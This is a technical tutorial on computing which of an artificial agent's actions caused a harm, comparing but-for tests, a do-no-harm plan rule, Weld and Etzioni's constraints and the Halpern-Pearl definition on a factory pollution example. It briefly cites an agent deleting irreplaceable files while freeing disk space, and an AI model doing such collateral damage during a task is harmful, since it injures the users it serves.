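# How to compute which of an artificial agent's actions caused a harm

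## Plans, traces and the question of who caused the harm

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner uses a description of what each action requires and what it changes to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The same description, together with a record of what happened, can help determine which actions caused a particular bad outcome. Researchers in computational ethics, who try to write moral rules in a form that software can apply, need to determine this because most of the rules they have formalised refer to what an action causes. Lawyers have worked on the question for much longer, mainly in tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injuries, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

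### Two factories and a lake

Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, study the question through a pollution case. A village takes its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake, and two factories discharge wastewater into the lake. One makes connected speakers for an online shop, the other makes life-saving medicines, and an automated agent runs production at each. The village's water plant can only handle water whose pollution indicator is below a threshold, and untreated waste from either factory alone is enough to reach it. A treatment plant normally cleans the medicine factory's waste first, but it has been out of order since the beginning of the month. Both factories start production, and the villagers lose their drinking water.

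To reason about this, a planner needs an action model, which describes the events that can happen and what each one does. Its basic elements are fluents, properties of the world that can change over time. The example has seven, each true or false at a given moment: the treatment plant is broken, there is speaker waste, there is medicine waste, the speaker factory provides jobs, the medicines are available, the lake is polluted (the indicator has reached the threshold), and the village has no water. A state specifies which of the seven are true. An event has preconditions, which the state must satisfy before the event can happen, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. Some events are actions, which also need an agent to decide on them. Others are exogenous and happen as soon as their preconditions hold. The example has two actions and two exogenous events.

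| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speakers | action | none | speaker waste; jobs |
| Launch medicines | action | none | medicine waste; medicines available |
| Discharge | exogenous event | speaker waste, or medicine waste and treatment plant broken | lake polluted |
| Water-plant fault | exogenous event | lake polluted | village has no water |

In this table, neither launch has any effect on the village, which loses its water two exogenous events later. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) makes the same distinction between actions and automatic events, and its model treats the agent's decision to act as a separate input with no preconditions. This modelling choice about free will is convenient because it gives a chain of causes a place to stop.

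A plan is a set of actions with times attached. Sarmiento and colleagues assume a deterministic world in which time moves in steps, so the plan, the initial state and the action model together fix everything that follows. Write Sₜ for the state at step t. Write Aₜ for the actual effects at that step, meaning those effects of the events happening at t that do not already hold in Sₜ, and ¬Aₜ for their opposites. The next state is then

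Sₜ₊₁ = (Sₜ ∖ ¬Aₜ) ∪ Aₜ

The actual effects replace whatever they contradict, and every other fluent stays as it was. The restriction to effects that do not already hold matters because it allows an event to happen and change nothing, as when somebody presses the "on" switch of a lamp that is already lit.

The trace is the resulting record of states and events, from the initial state to the end of the plan. In a valid trace, every event's preconditions hold when it happens, and every exogenous event happens whenever its conditions hold, unless a higher-priority event blocks it.

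Trace 1 is the joint launch, in which both agents start production at step 0.

| Step | New in the state | Events at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | treatment plant broken (all else false) | launch speakers; launch medicines |
| 1 | speaker waste; medicine waste; jobs; medicines available | discharge |
| 2 | lake polluted | water-plant fault; discharge again, without effect |
| 3 | village has no water | both exogenous events again, without effect |

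Trace 2 is the staggered launch, with the speakers at step 0 and the medicines at step 2.

| Step | New in the state | Events at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | treatment plant broken (all else false) | launch speakers |
| 1 | speaker waste; jobs | discharge |
| 2 | lake polluted | water-plant fault; launch medicines; discharge again, without effect |
| 3 | village has no water; medicine waste; medicines available | both exogenous events again, without effect |

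The discharge recurs because nothing in the model removes the waste. Sarmiento and colleagues omit the repeats from the trace they print for the joint launch, although their rule for exogenous events requires them. The repeats don't affect the states. In the staggered case, they put the medicine launch at step 1. A launch at step 2 gives the same verdict and makes the order of events easier to see, because the medicine waste first exists at step 3, when the village is already without water.

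The harmful fact in both traces is "The village has no water". A harmful fact is one that the modeller has marked as bad, usually by giving it a negative utility. In doing so, the modeller assumes an answer to the separate question of what makes an outcome a harm to someone.

### When either action would have been enough

Each factory's operators can argue that the village would have lost its water anyway because of the other factory. Lawyers call this overdetermination. Sarmiento and colleagues adopt the definition from legal scholar Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), which counts an injury as overdetermined if some other factor would have been sufficient to produce it without the act in question.

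*Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) illustrates the two ways this can happen with two fires, each capable of burning down a house. If the fires merge and then destroy the house, the causation is duplicative, meaning that both sufficient factors take effect together. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, the first has preempted the second. The joint launch is like the merged fires. In the staggered launch, the speaker waste reaches the lake first, so the medicine waste flows into a lake that is already too polluted for the water plant.

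Sarmiento and colleagues hold that both launches caused the harm in the joint case and that only the speaker launch did in the staggered case. Under American law, both launches would also count as causes in the joint case. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, has a special rule for such cases, which is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*. Under this rule, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause.

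Sarmiento and colleagues base these verdicts on what a sensible reader would expect, without deriving them from anything more basic. They then check whether a formal test gives the same verdicts. This seems fair as long as the intuitions are widely shared, and for these two cases they appear to be.

The staggered verdict depends, however, on how the modeller describes the harm. In the story, the second discharge raises the pollution to twice the threshold, but the model has a single true-or-false fluent for pollution, so it cannot represent the extra waste. If that waste made the outage last a week longer, the medicine launch would presumably be a cause of the additional week. A model without a fluent for the length of the outage cannot represent this.

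### Two shortcuts that fail

Much work in computational ethics uses no method for tracing causes. Sarmiento and colleagues identify two shortcuts that it uses instead, and illustrate both with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

One shortcut is to write the harm directly into the action, so that "pull the lever" has the effect that one person is dead and "do nothing" has the effect that five are. Anyone who applies a rule against intrinsically harmful actions must then condemn pulling the lever in the same way as shooting the person on the side track, only because of how the action was written down. In the factory example, the shortcut also makes the model false. If "launch medicines" had "the village has no water" among its effects, the launch would cut off the village's water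 even in a month when the treatment plant was working.

The remedy is to give actions only their immediate effects, so that the lever moves the trolley and the launch produces waste, and to let exogenous events produce the later effects. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of someone who switches on a light and, because the circuit is defective, starts a fire. Nobody would list a fire among the effects of switching on a light. A better description adds a separate event, the outbreak of fire, which occurs when the switch is pressed and the circuit is defective. The general description of the switch then stays the same. However, the action is no longer directly linked to the harm, so this approach also needs a method for finding the indirect link.

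The other shortcut is to compare the first state with the last and attribute every difference to the agent. This keeps the action definitions simple, but it gives wrong answers when other agents also act. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine that a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley diverts. That person was alive in the first state and is dead in the last, so the comparison attributes the death to the agent at the lever.

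The factories show the defect even more clearly. Traces 1 and 2 begin in the same state and reach the same state at step 3, where the same seven fluents are true. A method that uses only these two states must therefore give the same answer for the joint launch and the staggered launch. It would also credit the agent at the medicine factory with the jobs at the speaker factory. The two cases differ in the order of events in between, which only the trace contains.

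Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts have lasted because researchers mostly tested them on thought experiments, which have few factors, certain outcomes and two or three options for the agent. When several agents act at once, mistakes like the one in the hitman case become unavoidable.

### Causing a harm and being liable for it

Attributing a harm requires a claim of actual causation, which concerns one occasion, such as "Caitlyn's speeding caused her accident today." Berreby and colleagues distinguish this from general causation (philosophers often say type causation), which concerns a type of conduct, as in "Speeding causes accidents." Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, relates the two through causal laws. A causal law connects abstract types, for instance a blow of a certain force and the flattening of a certain kind of box. Only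 a particular blow can flatten a box, and it is an actual cause if all the other conditions in the law were also present on that occasion.

The planner's materials divide along the same line, with general causal knowledge in the action model and what happened on the occasion in the trace. In both traces, untreated medicine waste can pollute lakes and cut off villages' water, but this does not explain how the village lost its water in the staggered launch. Wright makes the related point that courts do not accept that an act caused an injury merely because it made such an injury more likely; the claimant must also address the other plausible explanations. Launching the medicines with the treatment plant broken was risky, but the outage in Trace 2 can be fully explained without it.

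Even a correct finding of actual causation leaves open whether anyone should answer for the harm. Wright divides legal responsibility into three inquiries. A court first asks whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, for example by being negligent or by creating an exceptionally dangerous situation. It then asks whether the wrongful aspect of the conduct contributed to the injury. Finally, it asks whether some principle releases the defendant from liability for an injury he or she wrongfully caused, which lawyers call the question of proximate cause. On Wright's account, only the second inquiry is about causation. It establishes causal responsibility, which means just that the defendant caused the outcome. The other two inquiries depend on norms and policy.

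In the joint launch example, the speaker factory might have a permit for its discharges and the medicine factory none, a complication that Sarmiento and colleagues raise. Permits matter to the first inquiry but not to the causal one, and both launches contributed to the outage. Under the third heading, Wright and Puppe include a limit on liability for injuries that would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody is legally responsible. The medicine factory's lawyers might cite the speaker factory's permitted discharge to argue that this limit applies. If they succeeded, the factory would escape liability, but the medicine launch would still be one of the causes of the outage.

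Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse whether something was *a* cause with whether it deserves to be singled out as *the* cause. In a nursery rhyme that Wright discusses, a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The economist Robert Cooter had called it absurd to say that the missing nail caused the downfall. Wright replies that this is absurd only if it means that the missing nail was *the* cause. It was plainly *a* cause, since the kingdom would have stood if the nail had been in place. According to Wright and Puppe, the American Law Institute confused the two questions for 75 years under phrases like "legal causation", and separated "factual causation" from "scope of liability" only in the third *Restatement*.

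Legal scholars disagree about whether the third inquiry is partly causal. *Proximate Cause Explained* recounts that legal formalists take proximate cause to be the everyday, descriptive notion of cause, while legal realists regard it as really a judgment about responsibility. Wright is close to the realists. If the formalists were right, a program that computed only his middle inquiry would leave out part of causation. His division has nonetheless been very influential. Fumerton and Kress (2001) write in *Causation and the Law* that the most successful recent work in the area is his attempt to separate actual from proximate causation and to analyse the former. His analysis is the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The division is also useful for software because it isolates a question that we may be able to answer from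 the action model and the trace, without first agreeing on what the agents ought to have done.

### What goes in and what comes out

A method for attributing harm takes in an action model, a trace, and a harmful fact together with the step at which it holds. It gives out a set of action occurrences, that is, actions paired with the steps at which agents performed them. For "the village has no water" at step 3, the answers that Sarmiento and colleagues expect are:

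- Trace 1: {(launch speakers, 0), (launch medicines, 0)}
- Trace 2: {(launch speakers, 0)}

The answer includes the step because an agent may perform the same action more than once, and only one performance may have mattered. The discharge and the water-plant fault are also causes of the outage, but no agent chose them, so a method has to trace the chain back through them to something an agent did. Sometimes the record doesn't go back far enough. The treatment plant was already broken at step 0, and the trace doesn't show who broke it or failed to repair it. Sarmiento and colleagues represent each such fact by a placeholder event before step 0, which at least shows where the record runs out. A gap in the middle of a record is worse because nothing marks it. If the log of the trolley case omits the hitman's shot, no test that relies on the log will identify him.

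## Removing actions from a plan to see whether the harm disappears

The simplest test of whether an action caused a harm is to ask what would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, or *conditio sine qua non*. In Wright's wording, an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. A planner can carry out the test with the action model it already has by removing the action from the plan, running the model again and checking whether the harmful fact still comes true.

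Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, apply the but-for test to the launch of each of the two factories. If we remove one launch, the other factory's waste still cuts off the village's water, so by this test neither launch caused the outage, whether the factories started together or hours apart. Sarmiento and colleagues expect readers to reject this result, but they point out that much of the work in computational ethics that traces causes relies on the same test.

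In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) apply this test to single actions. HERA is a software library that lets a robot judge an action by several ethical principles. Its models have true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, and an equation for each consequence. An action is an "actual but-for cause" of a consequence if both are true and the consequence becomes false when we set the action to false and recalculate the equations. In a footnote, they set aside computer scientist Joseph Halpern's more elaborate definitions as irrelevant to their purposes.

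The difficulty with the factories also arises in one of the HERA dilemmas. An overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the heaviest man into the sea, which would save the other three. He drowns either way, so setting the throw to false leaves him dead, and the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. All three ethical principles in the paper permit the throw. It may be permissible, but it is hard to accept that it didn't cause him to drown.

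### From one action to a whole plan

The actions in a plan depend on one another, so testing each one alone can miss something. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extended the test to whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019; journal version 2020). Their action models have the elements described earlier, except that exogenous events happen only at set times, and only if their preconditions hold. The models also include an empty action, ε, which is always possible and changes nothing.

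The method tests what would have happened without an action by replacing it with the empty action ε. The other actions keep their places in the plan, so removing the speaker launch doesn't make the medicine launch happen earlier.

Deleting an action from a plan often makes a later action impossible. For example, if an agent must open a valve before it can start production, deleting the valve opening means that production can't start. Under ordinary planning rules the whole plan would then be invalid, and there would be no final state to inspect. Lindner and colleagues therefore skip any action that has become impossible and continue with the rest. The deletion may also change the effects of actions that remain possible. In their model of the trolley problem, pulling the lever moves it to the other side, so deleting the first of two pulls reverses the effect of the second.

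Exogenous events still happen in the shortened plan, although the published definition is slightly wrong here. Read literally, it leaves the state unchanged whenever the agent skips an impossible action, so a trolley due to move at that step would stay where it was. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a master's project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, treats a skipped action as an empty one, after which exogenous events happen as usual. The simulation also continues until the last scheduled exogenous event is due, since a shortened plan might otherwise seem harmless only because it ended too early.

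The last step is to inspect the final state. For a plan π and any set D of its actions, write π − D for the plan with the actions in D replaced by ε. The do-no-harm rule then permits π if and only if:

for every harmful fact *f* that holds in the final state of π, and for every set D, *f* also holds in the final state of π − D.

In the 2018 workshop version, Lindner and colleagues state this more simply, calling a plan permissible only if "no part of the plan produces avoidable harm". A plan of empty actions always passes, since there is nothing to delete. The rule applies to each harmful fact separately and allows no trade-offs between them, so pulling the trolley lever fails even though it saves five people.

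Comparing the plan only with doing nothing can miss an avoidable harm. Lindner and colleagues explain why with a plan in which one action removes a harm that was there at the start and the next action brings it back. Suppose the village has no water, and an agent restores the supply and then pollutes the lake. If the agent had done nothing, the village would still have no water, so by this comparison the harm was unavoidable. But the village would have kept its water if the agent had stopped after restoring the supply.

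Deleting actions one at a time handles that case, but it fails when two actions are each sufficient for the harm. Also testing the deletion of all actions together isn't always enough. Suppose the agent restores the water and then launches both factories. Deleting any one action leaves the village without water, and so does deleting all three. The village has water only if we delete both launches and keep the repair. The rule has to cover every subset of actions because we don't know in advance which combination will matter.

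### The staggered launch over five steps

In this version of the staggered launch, one planner controls both factories. Its plan is ⟨launch speakers, ε, launch medicines, ε, ε⟩, which fills steps 0 to 4 and ends in the state at step 5. As in the earlier traces, each exogenous event takes a step of its own, whereas in the formalism of Lindner and colleagues it takes effect in the same step as the agent's action. There are four subsets to try.

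| Launches deleted | First waste | Lake polluted | Village loses water | No water at step 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | yes |
| medicines | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | yes |
| speakers | step 3 | step 4 | step 5 | yes |
| both | never | never | never | no |

The plan fails the do-no-harm rule because the village keeps its water when we delete both launches. This seems right, since a planner in charge of both factories could have prevented the outage. But the result doesn't identify which action caused the harm. We could report the smallest set of deletions that removes the harm, but that set is the pair of launches in both the staggered case and the joint launch, so reporting it wouldn't distinguish the two cases. It would also implicate the medicine launch in the staggered case, even though the waste from that launch first appeared when the village was already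 without water.

The result is worse when the factories have separate planners. If the speaker agent plans alone, with the medicine launch as an exogenous event at step 2, its plan contains a single real action, and deleting that action still leaves the village without water at step 5. The plan therefore passes the do-no-harm rule, even though the speaker factory's waste did the damage. The medicine agent's plan also passes, but for a good reason. The same two launches fail the rule when one planner chooses both, so a company could apparently make its plan permissible by handing one factory to a subsidiary.

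Lindner and colleagues accept this kind of result in an example they use for another purpose. In it, an agent's only action makes a harmful fact true, but an exogenous event would have made it true anyway. They count the plan as permissible under the do-no-harm rule because leaving out the action would not have prevented the harm.

I think the best defence of this rule is that it was designed for choosing plans, not for attributing harm. If the speaker agent is certain that the medicine factory will launch at step 2, holding back its own launch won't give the village water at step 5. Even as advice, though, the rule works badly if each agent takes the other's launch as given, because both plans pass and both factories launch, although the two agents together could have kept the water on. When used to attribute harm, the rule also gives the wrong answer about the speaker factory's waste.

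### Putting a date on the harm

Without the speaker launch, the village still loses its water, but at step 5 instead of step 3. If the modeller defines the harm as "the village has lost its water by step 3", deleting the speaker launch now removes the harm, while deleting the medicine launch doesn't. The but-for test then identifies only the speaker launch as a cause, which is the answer Sarmiento and colleagues expect.

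The do-no-harm rule only covers the final state, but Lindner and colleagues suggest a technique that can be adapted to harms that occur by a specific time. A modeller can add harm facts, which become true when a harm happens during the plan and then stay true. For the factories, a timed event could check the village's water supply at step 3 and, if there is no water, make "no water by step 3" permanently true. With this fact in the model, the speaker agent's plan fails the rule even if the medicine launch is exogenous, and the medicine agent's plan still passes.

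A modeller can also unintentionally choose the time at which the harm is assessed. Lindner and colleagues extend a plan with empty actions until the last time at which an exogenous event can happen. If the modeller lets the discharge and the water-plant fault happen only up to step 2, which is long enough to produce the actual outage, the final state is the one at step 3, and the speaker agent's plan fails. If the same events can happen up to step 4, the plan passes because the simulation runs longer, although nothing about the factories has changed.

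A modeller may have good reason to date harms deliberately. The village would have had water at steps 3 and 4 if the speaker factory had stayed shut, and losing it for those two steps is a real loss. The date also needn't be arbitrary, because the modeller can always use the step at which the harmful fact first became true in the trace, without knowing beforehand which action was responsible.

However, the result depends on how the harm is worded. Suppose an engineer holds back the polluted water for one step, so that the outage begins at step 4. If the harm is "an outage that begins at step 4", the engineer caused it, since the outage would otherwise have begun at step 3. Defining the harm as "no water at step 4" avoids this, because the village would have had no water at step 4 either way.

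Even with the right wording, dating the harm solves only part of the problem. In the joint launch, deleting either action still leaves the village without water at step 3, so the test identifies neither as a cause. The same happens in a case of preemption if the backup is equally fast, for example if the medicine factory would have started at step 0 had the speaker factory not done so. The but-for test also ties the speaker launch only to the missing water at steps 3 and 4, because from step 5 onwards the village would have had no water anyway. If the outage lasts for years, the test attributes almost none of it to any agent's action. Dating the harm is therefore legitimate for finding who made the outage come sooner, but not for finding who caused the outage as a whole.

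### Harm that was there at the start, and harm that a plan repairs

An earlier approach compares a plan's effects with the initial state instead of comparing the plan with shortened versions of itself. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) addresses agents that do damage while following orders, such as a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. It introduces two kinds of constraint. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if everything covered by C that is true at the start is still true after each action. The weaker restore(C) requires this only at the end of the plan, and the user's goal overrides it if the two conflict.

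With "the village has water" as the condition C, the approaches compare as follows.

| What happens to the water | dont-disturb | restore | Do-no-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off at the start; the plan restores it, then cuts it off again | passes | passes | fails |
| On at the start; the plan cuts it off, then restores it | fails | passes | passes |
| On at the start; the plan cuts it off for good | fails | fails, unless the goal requires it | fails, if some deletion would have kept it on |

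In the top row, Weld and Etzioni ask only that the agent create no new violations. If a file that should be private is already readable when the agent receives its command, the agent needn't protect it. Dont-disturb constraints can therefore never contradict each other, since an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. But an agent can also repair a village's water supply and then destroy it again without violating any constraint.

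The middle row shows a weakness of the do-no-harm rule, which allows a plan to cut off the water for a month if it turns the water back on before the end. If someone dies in the meantime, the rule still counts the death, because it is a separate harmful fact that restoring the water doesn't undo. But the rule doesn't count the month without water itself. The special harm facts described above are meant to address this problem, and they let the rule forbid temporary harm as dont-disturb does.

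Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent is the only cause of change in the world, so they can attribute every difference from the initial state to it. This before-and-after comparison fails once other agents can act, which is why it Wrongly held the agent at the trolley lever responsible for the hitman's victim. In the staggered launch, using it would mean attributing the outage to the medicine agent as well as the speaker agent. Weld and Etzioni list weakening the static-world assumption among their most important open questions.

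### The cost of trying every subset

Weld and Etzioni's constraints take little computation to enforce. When the planner considers adding an action, it checks the action's effects against each constraint, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The do-no-harm rule is harder to check because a plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 actions.

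Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the rule is co-NP-complete. Membership in co-NP means that if a plan breaks the rule, there is a short proof of it, consisting of a harmful fact and a set of deletions that removes that fact. Running the shortened plan once is enough to check the proof. It is harder to find such a set or to be sure that none exists. Completeness means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves co-NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

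The proof of hardness translates a well-known difficult problem, 3SAT, into a question about deletions. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three parts, and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The translation builds a plan in four stages:

1. For each variable, an action makes it true. All variables start out false, so deleting the action leaves the variable false, and each choice of deletions corresponds to one assignment.
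2. For each clause, an action records that the clause is satisfied if at least one of its three parts holds.
3. An action G achieves the plan's goal and, if every clause has been recorded as satisfied, removes a harm that was present from the start.
4. An action B brings the harm back.

The full plan always ends in harm because B comes last. Avoiding the harm requires deleting B, but G must also have removed the original harm, which it does only if the remaining actions satisfy every clause. The plan therefore breaks the rule exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method for checking plans would also solve 3SAT quickly. (As printed, G sets the harm variable to its harmful value. This is evidently a misprint, because the argument works only if G sets it to the harmless value.) The construction follows the same pattern as the example of the village whose water an agent restores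 and then cuts off, which was the original reason for looking at subsets.

These are worst cases, and some plans are easy to check. If the final state contains no harmful fact, Benninger's program accepts the plan without trying any deletions. When validating a finished plan, it stops at the first set of deletions that removes a harm. It also stores the states that the shortened plans reach, so it needn't run each plan from the beginning. But each further action can still double the number of states.

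Limiting the size of the subsets greatly reduces the number of runs. A plan with 30 actions has 30 single actions and 435 pairs, so checking every subset of one or two actions would take 465 runs. This would be enough to detect the avoidable outage when one planner controls both factories. If a third factory's waste could also cut off the water by itself, the check would miss the harm, because preventing the outage would require removing all three launches.

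## Holding other facts fixed: the Halpern-Pearl definition

If we delete the speaker launch from the staggered case, the medicine waste pollutes the lake two steps later, so the but-for test finds no cause. But in the actual trace, the medicine waste never brought the lake to the threshold, because the lake had already reached it. In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed asking the but-for question while holding facts like this one fixed. If we hold fixed that the medicine waste doesn't bring the lake to the threshold, then deleting the speaker launch does save the village's water. It is hard to say which facts we may hold fixed, so the definition has gone through three versions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives the latest and simplest version, which Halpern kept in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*.

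### From a plan to equations

The definition uses a structural causal model, in which each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a setting of all of them is called a context. Halpern considers only models without loops, in which the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a value we choose and recompute the other endogenous variables.

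(The word "exogenous" has two meanings here. The discharge is an exogenous event for a planner, but its variable is endogenous because an equation determines it.)

Finzi and Lukasiewicz (2012), in *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic*, map one formalism for reasoning about actions to causal models of this kind. For a deterministic action model like the one for the factories, we can do the translation with three rules, using a separate variable for each fluent and each event at every step:

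- An action variable is true at step t if the plan contains that action at t and its preconditions hold.
- An exogenous event variable is true at t if the event's preconditions hold at t.
- A fluent is true at t + 1 if some event at t makes it true, or if it was true at t and no event at t makes it false.

Write LS and LM for the two launches, SW and MW for the two kinds of waste, TB for "treatment plant broken", DW for the discharge, LP for "lake polluted", PF for the water-plant fault and NW for "no water". Leaving out the jobs and the medicines, the equations are:

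- SWₜ₊₁ = SWₜ ∨ LSₜ
- MWₜ₊₁ = MWₜ ∨ LMₜ
- TBₜ₊₁ = TBₜ
- DWₜ = SWₜ ∨ (MWₜ ∧ TBₜ)
- LPₜ₊₁ = LPₜ ∨ DWₜ
- PFₜ = LPₜ
- NWₜ₊₁ = NWₜ ∨ PFₜ

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The time indices keep the model free of loops because a fluent depends only on the previous step and an event depends only on the current state.

### The three conditions

Let M be the model, u the context and φ the harm. Let X be a set of one or more variables with actual values x. Halpern's modified definition says that X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

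- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the harm both happened.
- **AC2.** There are a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change the candidate and hold the variables in W at their actual values, the harm disappears.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. This keeps irrelevant extras out of causes.

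If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. If a cause contains several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. In his book he suggests treating "part of a cause" as what we ordinarily mean by "cause".

### The staggered launch

In the staggered launch, LS is true at step 0 and LM at step 2. The but-for test already identifies the speaker launch as a cause of "no water at step 3". It is harder to determine what caused the lack of water at step 5.

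The equations above give the wrong answer. If we set LS₀ to false, the medicine waste still cuts off the water by step 5. We could prevent this only by holding false a variable that was actually false, but every variable on the route from the medicine launch to the outage was true. The discharge at step 3 did happen, since the speaker waste was still there. So under these equations the speaker launch isn't a cause by itself, but the two launches together are, which makes the medicine launch part of the cause.

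The translation has lost something. In the action model, the discharge at step 3 had no actual effect, because the lake was already polluted. The equation LPₜ₊₁ = LPₜ ∨ DWₜ doesn't record this. We can restore it by replacing the discharge with two events, CS for "speaker waste crosses the threshold" and CM for "medicine waste crosses the threshold", each of which requires that the lake isn't yet polluted:

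- CSₜ = SWₜ ∧ ¬LPₜ
- CMₜ = MWₜ ∧ TBₜ ∧ ¬LPₜ
- LPₜ₊₁ = LPₜ ∨ CSₜ ∨ CMₜ

The lake becomes polluted at the same times as before, but CM is now false throughout the staggered launch, and we can hold it fixed at false.

| Scenario | Speaker waste crosses | Medicine waste crosses | No water at step 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | step 1 | never | yes |
| No speaker launch | never | step 3 | yes |
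| No speaker launch, CM₃ held false | never | step 4 | no |
| No medicine launch | step 1 | never | yes |

In the third row, the medicine waste crosses the threshold one step later, too late to cut off the water by step 5. This satisfies AC2 with W = {CM₃}, so the speaker launch is a cause. The medicine launch isn't a cause, because removing it changes only the medicine waste and the supply of medicines, and every variable we might hold fixed on the speaker side already has its actual value. The pair of launches isn't a cause either, by AC3, because the speaker launch is enough on its own.

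Halpern reaches the same result for a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw.

### The joint launch

The same equations cover the joint launch, with LM true at step 0 instead of step 2. Both kinds of waste now cross the threshold at step 1. If we remove only the speaker launch, CM₁ is still true, so holding it at its actual value changes nothing. Neither launch alone is a cause. Removing both saves the water, so the pair is a cause and each launch is part of it.

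The original 2001 definition counts each launch as a cause. Its version of AC2 has two parts. The first, AC2(a), lets us set the variables in W to any values, including ones they never had. Such a setting is called a contingency. If we suppose that the medicine factory stayed shut, the outage depends on the speaker launch. If we instead suppose that the speaker launch never happened, the outage depends on the medicine launch.

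With that much freedom, AC2(a) alone would also make the medicine launch a cause in the staggered case, since we could suppose that the speaker factory stayed shut. AC2(b) prevents this by requiring the harm to persist under the contingency, with the candidate cause in place, even if we return any of the variables outside W to their actual values. With the speaker factory shut and CM₃ returned to "false", the village still has water at step 5, so the medicine launch fails AC2(b).

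This wasn't enough, as Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed in 2003. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B shot and C didn't. An updated version in 2005 tightened AC2(b) to exclude this. The modified definition excludes it more simply, because B didn't shoot and we may not suppose that he did. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

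For the joint launch, the disagreement is mostly about wording if we count parts of causes as causes. Halpern sees some value in the new wording because it distinguishes two factories that could each do the damage alone from two that could only do it together. If both launches were needed to cause the harm, each would be a but-for cause, and so a cause by itself.

### The verdict depends on the variables

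A less careful modeller might leave out time and write a single equation for the outage, NW = LS ∨ LM. This equation is correct for both the joint and the staggered launch, and LS and LM are true in both cases. Any definition that uses only the equation and the values therefore gives the same result for both. The modified definition gives the pair of launches as the cause, and the original gives each launch as a cause.

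Adding variables can also change the verdict on a single case. Halpern shows this for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. His argument applies to the joint launch as follows.

| Variables added to NW = LS ∨ LM | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| none | each launch | the pair |
| "speaker launch only", "medicine launch only", "both launches" | each launch | each launch |
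| "medicine launch only" | speaker launch | speaker launch |

In the last row, the new variable is LM ∧ ¬LS, and the village has no water if LS or the new variable is true. The outage occurs in the same circumstances as before, but the medicine launch is no longer part of a cause. Halpern considers this desirable, because someone who includes only that variable evidently cares only whether the speaker factory was responsible.

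That is reasonable if one person builds the model to answer their own question. It is less reasonable in a dispute between the factories, because the medicine factory's engineers could clear their employer by choosing which variable to add. Deriving the equations from an action model limits this freedom. The crossing variables follow the same rule for both factories, and the plan alone determines whether the model describes a joint or a staggered launch. But we still had to notice that the direct translation was too coarse, and we noticed because it gave an answer we didn't want.

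The range of values a variable can take can also matter. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, both companies are causes under every version of the definition. If 50 were enough, the case has the same structure as the joint launch. If 80 were needed, only A is a cause under the modified definition. B is also a cause under the original, but only if the model allows A to dump an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, in which case the fish would die only if B dumped its share too. Halpern doubts that B's status should depend on whether the model includes such amounts. He notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause, and suggests handling the case with a graded measure of blame.

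### Contingencies that could never happen

The third row of the staggered table has untreated medicine waste at step 3 but a clean lake at step 4. The action model rules this out, because an exogenous event must happen whenever its conditions hold. Sarmiento and colleagues object that a causal inquiry should be factual and that contingencies like this one are not. They also think that choosing which contingencies to allow is close to making a policy choice. They quote a recorded talk from 2018 in which Halpern concedes that by holding Billy's rock fixed he is "sort of violating the way the world works". He adds that he tried many other definitions and seemed to need this to get the right results.

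One can reply that every counterfactual test overrides some part of the model. Even the but-for test sets a launch to "false" regardless of what led the agent to launch. The contingency is also meant to close off a route that the harm didn't take, not to predict what would have happened. This seems a fair defence of the staggered verdict, but overriding the model in the same way gives bad results in other cases.

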